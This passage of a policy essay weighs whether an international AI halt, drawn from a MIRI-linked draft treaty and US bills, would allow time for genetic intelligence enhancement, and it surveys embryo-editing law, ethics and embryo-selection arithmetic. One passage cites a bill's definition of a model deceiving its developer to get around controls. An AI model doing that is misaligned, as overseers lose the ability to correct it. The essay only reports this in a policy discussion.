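Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only about two weeks to pass 10<sup>22</sup>, so the lower limit relies much more on people reporting what they do.

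The chip limit would soon stop working if algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cited, roughly threefold a year. After five years, the same 16 chips could do in six days what now takes them four years. The agreement therefore also bans research that advances frontier AI or would make violations harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview these researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. Inspectors from both the US and China would have to give written, on-site approval for any training run between the two main limits. Any unfamiliar technique they found in the code would suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.

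The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for much longer, since leaders could shorten it later. They also think the halt has to cover the whole world. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US-only halt, and that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Both periods are too short for enhancement methods that start with an embryo to make a difference.

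### What it would leave for biology

The compute limits would barely affect embryo selection. Suppose researchers build a polygenic score from a million people and a million genetic variants, or 10<sup>12</sup> data points. Processing each data point a thousand times, with two operations each time, takes 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, which is one five-millionth of the lower limit. Better scores mostly require more people who have both given DNA and taken a cognitive test.

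Some larger biological models would stay legal too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. But Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model from the Arc Institute, would exceed the upper limit. It has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per letter, which gives 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

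DNA models like Evo 2 matter more for editing than for selection because they may help to find the variants that affect the brain. An editor has to change those variants themselves, whereas an embryo score can use others that tend to be inherited with them. Geneticists could keep using Evo 2, but would need an exemption to train a larger successor.

The agreement allows exemptions for "medical technology" and for anything else that the head of its technical body considers safe, including runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Either the US or China could veto an exemption. Raising a healthy child's intelligence may not count as medicine, and a government might not want to help a rival do it. The developer of a run large enough to need approval must also let the technical body's staff examine all the training data. This could be difficult for human genetics, because both governments restrict foreign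 access to their citizens' genetic data.

| Tool | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Polygenic scores | Unrestricted |
| A new model on the scale of AlphaFold 2 | Unrestricted |
| A new model on the scale of Evo 2 | Banned without an exemption |
| Existing general models, such as Claude | Legal to use, with limits on further training |
| Stronger general models | Banned |
| A working brain emulation | Probably counts as AI |

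Brain emulation would conflict with the agreement more than any other form of enhancement. The agreement defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, which describes an emulated person fairly well. Its research ban may also expand to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. A halt that works for genetic enhancement might therefore forbid emulation, the only form of enhancement that could avoid the speed limits of biology.

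For genetics, the larger loss is the stronger general AI that nobody would be allowed to build. The delay depends on how much of the work is analysis and design. Suppose a method takes 15 years to develop, including five years of analysis and design that stronger AI would do ten times as fast. Development would then take 10.5 years with the AI. If the first enhanced researchers start work 20 years after the method is ready, the whole programme takes 30.5 years with stronger AI and 35 without it. These numbers are invented, and stronger AI might also find a method that needs fewer experiments. But it couldn't make a child grow up faster, and researchers would still have to wait for cells to divide before they could see whether an engineered cell had developed normally.

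More seriously, the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote it to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research. If such AI already exists, they say, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be more invasive. Less than a year after the draft appeared, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A halt that began now might therefore restrict the models that geneticists already use, or at least subject geneticists' use of them to inspection. Even then, laboratories could do genetics as they did in 2020. Laws on editing embryos are a separate obstacle that an AI treaty would not remove.

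### The three US proposals

All three American proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced AI tested, and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds large differences in how much power they would give the government.

Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers. The original version, from July, let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Because that power depends on the danger from a particular model, it would be very hard to use it to ban building anything better for 20 years.

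Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. A hostile regulator could refuse every application, but companies could presumably keep building better models for their own use. This would be an inadequate halt, because AI that automates research is dangerous even if only the company that built it uses it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

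Nothing in the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote prevents a regulator from setting the permitted growth at zero, although companies would surely sue. A milder limit would not give enhancement enough time. If superhuman AI were three years away, regulators would have to slow progress to about an eighth of its current rate to make those three years last 25.

| Proposal | Main power over progress | Could it halt AI for decades? |
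|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models | No, it would delay particular models |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse a licence for release | No, it would delay releases |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Limit the growth of capabilities | Only in the US, and only if every later government kept the limit |

Over 20 years, "every later government" means the winners of five presidential elections. Foreign developers would also keep going, and MIRI estimates that the first would catch up within about six months. So the SAFE AI Act could be the American part of an international halt, but it can't stop development worldwide by itself.

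Its emergency power is narrower. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes a "targeted" authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin. Only one sponsor is a Republican, and none of the three proposals is law.

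For someone considering enhancement, these bills might be most useful for revealing bad news about AI. The official summary of the July FRONTIER bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A few reports of such incidents could turn distrust of AI into political support for a much stronger law.

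### Two plans for leaving a pause

People who agree on stopping AI can disagree completely about how the pause should end. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a halt followed by human enhancement. The alternative is a slowdown in which AI keeps helping with alignment under supervision, and developers move ahead as the evidence improves. Amodei has proposed this kind of pacing, and the SAFE AI Act could enforce it.

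The MIRI draft suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field and an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

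Enhancement isn't on this list, which is a little surprising given what MIRI's leaders say elsewhere, but it could still be the way to meet the conditions. If Yudkowsky is right that present researchers can't tell a real solution from a bogus one, a consensus among them would mean little, and governments might lift the halt because of a mistake. The record of success would also come from older models or ones within the training limits, which may be a poor guide to superintelligence. Enhanced people might judge better whether it was safe to resume, though they might conclude that it wasn't.

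Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research "might work" if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they think an AI able to solve alignment would probably be dangerous to build, and they doubt that developers would have good grounds for relying on an earlier AI.

I find this argument persuasive against a short pause that relies entirely on automation, but less so against any use of AI. The case for a supervised slowdown is that it keeps AI's help with work that people can check and gives up fewer of AI's other benefits. Its weakness is that somebody has to notice when supervision stops working, and Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can reliably predict when a new model will become dangerous.

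A halt on stronger AI would still leave existing AI available. Anthropic's agents trained small models for about half an hour on one chip. On an H100, that is less than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, thousands of times below the lowest limit in the draft. But the draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes training algorithms, data curation and post-training, which many alignment researchers work on. Depending on how regulators applied this definition, a halt could allow AI-assisted alignment research to continue on existing models or unintentionally outlaw much of it.

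Enhancement is a much more valuable hedge under a full halt than under a supervised slowdown, as some made-up figures illustrate. Suppose governments impose a full halt in 100 cases, and people solve alignment without enhancement in 30 of them. If enhancement arrives in time and works in half of the other 70, it rescues 35. Now suppose there are 100 supervised slowdowns, and continued AI help solves alignment in 70 of them. Because the slowdown is also shorter, suppose enhancement rescues only a tenth of the remaining 30, or 3. Enhancement adds less under a supervised slowdown both because AI-assisted alignment work continues, which leaves fewer failures to insure against, and because enhancement has less time to succeed.

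### If the pause breaks down

A country could leave the agreement openly, hide a project or never join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might be tempted to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. They also chose to let AI chips continue to exist so that people could keep using present AI, which means a country that broke the agreement might be able to move quickly toward superintelligence. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

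The precedents in the draft include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships but expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving. A child born when the powers signed it would have been 14 when it expired. The draft also cites the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has lasted for more than half a century, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons. That is a fair success for nuclear arms control, but a single such exception could defeat the purpose of a treaty on superintelligence.

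An early collapse of the restrictions on AI would hurt enhancement more than ordinary alignment research. Suppose a team of ordinary researchers makes one unit of progress a year, and a genetic programme with the same funding makes none for 25 years and then ten units a year. The 25 years are the time it takes for scientists to develop the method and for the children to grow up.

| Pause ends after | Ordinary research | Genetic enhancement |
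|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 0 |
| 20 years | 20 | 0 |
| 25 years | 25 | 0 |
| 30 years | 30 | 50 |

Enhancement overtakes ordinary research only after almost 28 years. If the pause collapses in year 20, the programme will have produced some gifted teenagers who haven't done any alignment research. It would be worse if the pause ended just after they grew up, because AI companies would be very keen to hire them.

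A half-finished programme may still have some value. The laboratory methods would survive, and a later programme could build on them if fear led countries to stop AI again. The children might still become useful if the first companies to resume AI development made slower progress than expected. A credible programme might also help the pause last, since leaders may find it easier to maintain an expensive ban when they can see how it is supposed to end. But it could shorten the pause if one country came to see another's gifted children as a strategic threat.

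A funder who expects any pause to be fragile therefore has reason to favour methods that produce results in less than a generation. Adult brain editing would fall far short of Benson-Tilsen's target, but if it worked, adults who already knew the field could use the gain within a few years, and the pause wouldn't have to last while enhanced children grew up.

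## When biotechnology is the more restricted of the two: the law on editing embryos

Most countries that could develop heritable genome editing forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so enhancement by this method could still be illegal even if a halt on AI allowed enough time to develop it.

### The embryos edited in 2026

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported that it had changed single letters of DNA in human embryos without breaking their chromosomes. The laboratory had earlier tried to remove a mutation in a gene called EYS with CRISPR-Cas9, the standard editing tool, which cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. The repair failed in about half of the embryos, and some lost the whole chromosome. Egli told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that this had "absolutely catastrophic consequences".

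Base editing, the newer method, nicks only one strand and converts one letter into another. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, used it on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on HBG1 and HBG2, which help to make the fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because they were already well studied. In one experiment they injected the editor as a protein into fertilised eggs and later examined 77 cells from 13 embryos. The PCSK9 edit was in both copies of the gene in 61% of the cells, in one copy in 23% and in neither in 16%. In all 117 cells they checked for damage, the chromosomes carrying the target genes were intact.

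The method still has serious faults:

- **Mosaicism.** In seven of nine embryos, different cells carried different versions of the PCSK9 gene. Clinics normally test an embryo by taking a few cells from its outer layer, which doesn't form the fetus, so a test on a mosaic embryo can give the wrong answer about the future child.
- **Edits in the wrong place.** A short piece of RNA guides the editor to its target. The HBG guide also led it to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and at the worst of these the editor changed about 37% of the DNA sequences, compared with 52% at the right one. The PCSK9 guide was much better, with one wrong site edited less than 1% of the time.
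- **Embryo death.** When the researchers injected RNA instructions for making the editor instead of the protein itself, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions. With the protein, 8 of 25 did.

Jerabek and colleagues, whose study *Nature* published in September, call clinical use "premature". Jerabek said the aim was never to develop a way of modifying human embryos, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

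Enhancement would be much harder than this, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants. If each edit reached both copies of its gene in 61% of cells, independently of the others, only 0.7% of cells would have all of ten edits (0.61<sup>10</sup>), and practically none would have all of a hundred. An embryo wouldn't need every edit to benefit, but each additional guide RNA adds to the chance of changing the wrong gene.

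A second group had similar success in June. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower and colleagues (2026) used base editing to disable the NANOG gene and found that human embryos need it to form the cells that become the fetus. They did this to study development and want broad public support before anyone uses editing in a clinic, according to Nature Asia (2026).

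### Who wants to use it

Cathy Tie launched the start-up Origin Genomics in March 2026, after Tie's previous embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, closed. Origin's launch statement calls the closure a "constructive conclusion", but Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" in a post quoted by Undark (2026). Origin says it will only do research, will work only in the United States, and will study only severe inherited diseases with well-understood causes. In an interview excerpt republished as Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, Tie was asked whether this opposition to enhancement was permanent and left the question open, replying that "the technology is not ready for that".

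The Columbia research has closer links to enhancement. One of its funders was Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos. Zimmer reports that the next stage has funding from Nucleus Genomics, which already screens embryos for genes linked to intelligence. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, called the work "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements" in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. Egli disagreed because the experiments had shown toxicity, which he said nobody could justify without a medical need.

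### How the United States blocks heritable editing

No federal law makes it a crime to edit an embryo and start a pregnancy with it, but Congress gets nearly the same result through the budget. A clinical trial of a new gene therapy needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, the annual spending law has forbidden the FDA to use its money even to acknowledge an application for a trial that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The FDA therefore can't approve such a trial, however safe the method or severe the disease.

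Congress has to keep renewing this ban. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the provision out of its bill, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. WYSU (2025) reported in August that some observers thought the rules might change, given the Trump administration's support for IVF and dislike of regulation. If the provision lapsed, the FDA could consider an application, but it would have good reasons to refuse one for a healthy embryo.

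Laboratory research is less restricted. For three decades Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions, but privately funded research is legal. Universities usually send privately funded embryo research through ethics review, as Columbia did, though Scientific American reports that no law requires it. According to Komor, American academics refrained from editing embryos mainly because of a "gentleman's agreement", which the Columbia team may have broken.

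Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal rules, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. These laws let patients use some treatments that the FDA hasn't approved. The approach looks weak, because a state can't lift a federal prohibition, and the laws exist for patients who are already ill, whereas an embryo chosen for enhancement isn't.

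### The law in other countries

Britain has a more direct ban. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, a clinic may place only a "permitted" embryo in a woman, and an embryo whose DNA has been altered doesn't qualify. Scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory if they have a licence and stop within 14 days.

In 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth in China of twin girls from edited embryos, and a court later revealed that a third child had been born. He went to prison for three years and paid a fine of three million yuan for violating medical regulations. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Canada and Australia also treat heritable editing as a crime. About 30 European countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, which allows changes to the human genome only for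 medical purposes and never with the aim of altering a person's descendants.

A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant rules in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Two of the four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, but the count is consistent with the laws above.

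Britain has relaxed one such ban. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In 2015 Parliament allowed doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, a change that daughters can pass on. Doctors in Newcastle reported eight births a decade later, in 2025, even though the treatment was meant to prevent severe disease, was confined to a single regulated clinic and had gone through years of public consultation before the law changed. Intelligence enhancement would have a much weaker medical case and would need far more births.

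### What is legal for each route

The main enhancement routes face very different rules in the United States and Britain.

| Route | What the law allows | What it bars | Does it treat enhancement differently from preventing disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | US: selection for any trait, including predicted intelligence. UK: selection against serious inherited conditions | UK: selection for intelligence | US: no. UK: yes |
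| Heritable editing | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy | No, the bans cover both |
| Eggs or sperm made from stem cells | Laboratory research | UK: use in fertility treatment. US: use without FDA permission, which nobody has | No |
| Editing of adult cells | Approved therapies and trials | Use without a regulator's permission | Not by name, but regulators weigh the risk against a medical benefit |
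| Brain implants | Approved devices and trials | Use without a regulator's permission | Not by name, but regulators weigh the risk against a medical benefit |

American law is most permissive toward the weakest genetic method. Parents can already choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence, but they can choose only from the embryos they have, and the expected gain is small. Heritable editing could in principle raise intelligence much further, but no American regulator is allowed to approve it.

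Eggs and sperm made from stem cells would give parents hundreds of embryos to choose from instead of a handful. They might also let a laboratory select over several generations of cells without waiting for each generation to grow into adults. British law excludes them almost by accident, because it defines a permitted egg as one that comes from a woman's ovaries and permitted sperm as coming from a man's testes. Parliament could amend those definitions to help infertile couples without debating enhancement, and the same change would make embryo selection stronger wherever selection for intelligence is legal.

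A ban on embryo selection is also much harder to enforce than a ban on editing, because selection leaves no trace in a child's DNA. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients were requesting their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to an American company for scores their own clinics couldn't provide.

### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. ISCT (2025) warns of edits in the wrong place and of mosaicism, whose harm could be irreversible and pass to later generations. It adds that parents can already avoid passing on many diseases by testing embryos or using donated eggs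 or sperm.

*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the case in August, after the Columbia results, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler had also asked for a temporary moratorium, though he calls the Columbia research "exciting" in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026). The industry has a commercial interest here as well as a concern for children, because its members sell or develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could bring restrictions on those treatments too.

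The moratorium has no legal force, and it would directly delay enhancement only if editing became good enough to use before the moratorium ended. A moratorium that ends in 2035 would cause a four-year delay if the method were ready in 2031, and none if it were ready in 2040. Editing seems much more likely to be ready after the moratorium ends, given the faults in the 2026 experiments and the number of edits that enhancement would need.

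A moratorium still hinders development indirectly, because investors are less willing to fund a method that nobody is allowed to use, and the moratorium can be renewed. Some evidence about safety can also come only from births. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American, "The real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child." A rule that allows no births until the method is proven safe could therefore last indefinitely.

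### Would a public that halted AI accept enhancement?

The political mood that stops AI might also stop enhancement. Both could change humanity permanently, and the people who would live with the results have little say in either. Some of the same institutions object to both. The Catholic Church, for example, rejects IVF and embryo editing, and in 2023 Pope Francis called for a binding treaty on AI.

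The world's restraint in editing human embryos is one of the better precedents for restraint over AI. The summary of Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, lists germline engineering with nuclear and chemical weapons as cases that might show whether such restraint is possible. This precedent is awkward for anyone who wants an AI halt followed by heritable editing, because they have to praise the restraint as a model and then ask governments to abandon it.

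Polls suggest that people would distinguish between kinds of enhancement, and between enhancement and medicine. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60% to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. A majority may well favour restricting both superhuman AI and gene editing for intelligence.

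People are more open to enhancement when asked what they would do for their own children. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of Americans would probably use embryo screening, and 28% gene editing, to raise a child's chance of getting into a top college by only two percentage points. The researchers asked respondents to assume that both were free and safe. These answers don't amount to support for a national programme, but a ban can become unpopular if parents privately want what it forbids.

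The PCSK9 edit shows how the law might come to allow enhancement without anyone voting for it. The Columbia embryos had no disease-causing mutation for the edit to correct. In a child, it would lower cholesterol and probably the risk of heart disease, which puts it in Pew's middle category. A regulator that approved it would have accepted, in principle, editing healthy embryos to improve them. Edits to reduce the risk of dementia might come next, and some of the variants involved may also affect intelligence. Experts may already be growing less opposed. The Center for Genetics and Society complains in *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* that when the Hastings Center for Bioethics held a debate in April on editing human life, both speakers argued in favour.

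Enhancement also has a legal advantage over AI restrictions, because it needs only one capable country to allow it, while a halt on AI needs every capable country to comply. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a baby after mitochondrial replacement. He had done part of the procedure in Mexico because American rules prevented it. Clinics could take embryo editing abroad in the same way. But a clinic that serves a few rich travellers would produce only a handful of children, and the hedge needs many extraordinary researchers. A public programme large enough to produce them would need a government's open support.

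Fear of AI might create that support, though it would be rash to assume so. A government that had halted AI because it expected a catastrophe, and had no other way to end the halt safely, would have a stronger reason to permit enhancement than any government has now. Governments have loosened medical rules in emergencies before, most recently for Covid vaccines, but those vaccines went to people who could refuse them, after trials on tens of thousands of volunteers.

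### The ethical objections

The risk to the child is the objection most likely to keep heritable editing illegal. When parents would otherwise pass on a terrible disease, a risky edit may still be good for the child. An edit for intelligence exposes a healthy child to the same risks for a benefit the child could live well without. Advocates can reply that greater intelligence is good for the person who has it, and that parents accept some risk whenever they conceive. The reply is reasonable if the risk is small, but the 2026 experiments don't show that it is.

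The AI argument makes this objection harder to answer, because the child bears all of the medical risk while most of the hedge's expected benefit goes to the rest of humanity. American rules on research with children normally allow only slight risks when the child can't expect to benefit. A regulator who followed the same principle would not count the chance that the child might help to prevent a catastrophe in 2055 as a reason to allow an edit.

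Consent is a weaker objection, since nobody consents to their own genes. It applies more strongly to editing than to selection. If parents choose a different embryo, a different child is born, and that child can't complain of having been made worse off, because the alternative was never to exist. An edited child could have existed without the edit, so a mistake harms a particular person. This gives lawmakers a principled reason to allow selection and bar editing, as American law does in practice. Neither method gives anyone the right to decide the child's career. The consent objection would apply fully to a programme that pressed its children to work on alignment. Without that pressure, the programme would depend on enough of them choosing to do so.

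The usual reply to the charge of inequality is that enhancement should be cheap and available to everyone, as Benson-Tilsen wants. Wider access would also strengthen the hedge by increasing the number of enhanced people. But it would require public money, and taxpayers who think it wrong to edit babies for intelligence are unlikely to want to pay for it.

Eugenics is the most politically damaging charge against enhancement. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials considered them unintelligent. Defenders of enhancement answer that the evil lay in the coercion, which is absent when parents choose freely. This answer works well for a private clinic, but less well for a government that subsidises the birth of very intelligent children because it needs them for national survival, even if no one is forced to take part. Advocates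 would probably win legal permission more easily by talking about health and parental choice than about AI, but they would then be hiding the reason they care about most.

Adult brain editing and brain implants avoid several of these problems. An adult can consent, can already be an alignment researcher, and passes no changes on to descendants if the treatment reaches only the brain. Regulators would still want evidence of a medical benefit, but a treatment for dementia could provide the first safety data. Doctors in the United States may generally prescribe an approved treatment for other purposes. The legal path is therefore much clearer for adults than for embryos, although the methods for adults are further from working.

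## How long enhancement takes, from laboratory method to working researchers

Parents can already use one form of genetic enhancement, embryo selection, but it adds only a few IQ points. Each of the stronger methods depends on a laboratory step that nobody has achieved in humans, and the resulting children would then have to grow up. Even on a fairly optimistic schedule, the first of these children would start working as researchers in 2056.

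### The arithmetic of embryo selection

When parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score for intelligence, the expected gain over an average embryo is:

expected best of *n* draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

The first term is how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve is on average. It is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The second term is 15/√2, or 10.6 IQ points, rather than the usual 15, because only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies between children of the same parents. The third is the correlation between score and IQ, which is the square root of the share of variation the score explains.

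For ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × (15/√2) × √0.10, or about 5 points.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked a similar formula by simulation. They combined the genomes of real adults into simulated embryos, then ranked the embryos with a score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the best of ten gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5. The formula above gives similar gains of 3.4 and 2.6 points.

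Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper on embryo selection gives a much larger gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos, in a table that the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) discusses. They used the same mathematics but assumed that siblings' predicted IQs would have a spread of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. No existing score explains nearly that much. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which analyzes the state of the art in 2016 and 2017, estimated that the common variants such scores rely on explain about a third of the variation, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 9 points.

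A score's accuracy among unrelated people can also overstate its usefulness for choosing embryos. Parents who carry variants linked to high test scores may also give their children more books and better schools, so part of the score's accuracy may come from differences between homes. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it predicts differences between siblings.

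The best recent results come from a commercial score, which its makers tested on 4,642 pairs of siblings. The score's accuracy, on the scale the formula uses, was 0.41 among people in general and 0.36 between siblings. The comparison measured intelligence imprecisely, with a reasoning test of only 13 questions, and correcting for this raised the sibling figure to about 0.45. For ten embryos, the formula gives about 6 points without the correction and 7 with it. The makers keep the score's construction secret, so outsiders can't fully verify these numbers.

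These estimates are close to a sceptic's maximum. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by a geneticist, took 14% of the variation between siblings as the most that any polygenic score could explain, and calculated a maximum gain of about 6 points. The commercial score already explains nearly 13%, or 20% after correction for imperfect tests. The sceptic's maximum also came from imperfect tests, so a similar correction would probably raise it. The two sides disagree much more about whether a gain of 6 points is worth having than about its size.

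Real patients would gain less. Some embryos are abnormal, some don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so parents often can't use the one with the highest score. Branwen accounted for these losses using figures from two groups of IVF patients. A theoretical gain of about 3 points shrank to 0.4 in one group and 0.7 in the other. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who chose among ten embryos with a score that explained 15% of the variation. The child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, with about a one in four chance of being below the population average.

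### Why a few points are not enough

In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says the aim is to enable people to be "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose". His target of seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points, about 15 times the gain from selecting among ten embryos.

A small average gain has a proportionally larger effect at the top of the range. Among a million ordinary people, about 1,350 have an IQ above 145. If the whole million gained 6 points, about 4,700 would. That would be excellent for a country that wanted more scientists, and it might well help alignment research. But it would mostly add people at levels of ability that already exist. Only about one person in 50 billion would reach seven standard deviations above the current average.

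Creating 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the expected gain from selecting the best one, from 1.54 to 3.24 standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), which announced their work, suggested that repeated selection might be the only form of enhancement, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to substantially change the odds of a good outcome from AI.

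### Stronger genetic methods and their unsolved steps

Repeated selection, or iterated embryo selection, would fit many generations into a few years of laboratory work. Technicians would pick the embryos with the highest scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next embryos. Nobody would be born until after the last round. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less. If each round took six months and gained 7 points, 15 rounds would add 105 points in seven and a half years.

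Later rounds would gain less than that, because selection uses up the variation it works on. The score would also become less reliable as the genomes diverged from those in the original data. To avoid inbreeding, technicians would probably need many donors, so the child would share less DNA with the couple raising it.

The unsolved step is making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have bred mice this way, but the human process is harder and much slower. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first human birth from such cells by 2033. Fifteen rounds of selection would require the process to work 15 times in a row, rather than the one time needed for that birth. If each round had a 5% chance of causing hidden damage, fewer than half of the cell lines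 would be undamaged after all 15.

Chromosome selection would choose each chromosome in a genome separately. A child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, one from each of the parent's 23 pairs. An ordinary embryo gets a mix of good and bad chromosomes, and their effects mostly cancel out. Choosing the better chromosome from every pair would let the gains add up.

A rough calculation, ignoring the shuffling of DNA between the two copies of each chromosome, puts the gain at about 26 points. With an accuracy of 0.45, siblings' predicted IQs have a spread of about 4.8 points. If all 46 chromosomes contribute equally, each has a spread of 4.8/√46, or 0.7 points. On average, the better copy in a pair beats the pair's mean by 0.8 times that spread, or 0.56 points, and 46 such choices give the total. This is more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos and not far from Branwen's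 estimate of two standard deviations, but only a quarter of the way to Benson-Tilsen's target.

Current methods of reading a chromosome destroy it, so technicians would need another way to learn what it carries. They would then have to move it intact into an egg. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the founder of a gene-editing company, suggests using tiny instruments to collect chromosomes from several sperm and put them in the same egg. This would avoid what Benson-Tilsen calls the main bottleneck, because chromosomes from natural sperm should already have the chemical marks an embryo needs. The founder thinks it might work within a couple of years if the research is straightforward, but acknowledges that almost nobody has tried it.

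Editing many sites offers the largest gains in theory. According to the same essay, 500 edits would raise a child's expected IQ by about 50 points, while choosing among 500 embryos would raise it by about 12. Each edit would add a tenth of a point on average, so a large gain would require hundreds of edits. The founder expects perhaps five edits to be feasible in a newly fertilised egg before it starts dividing.

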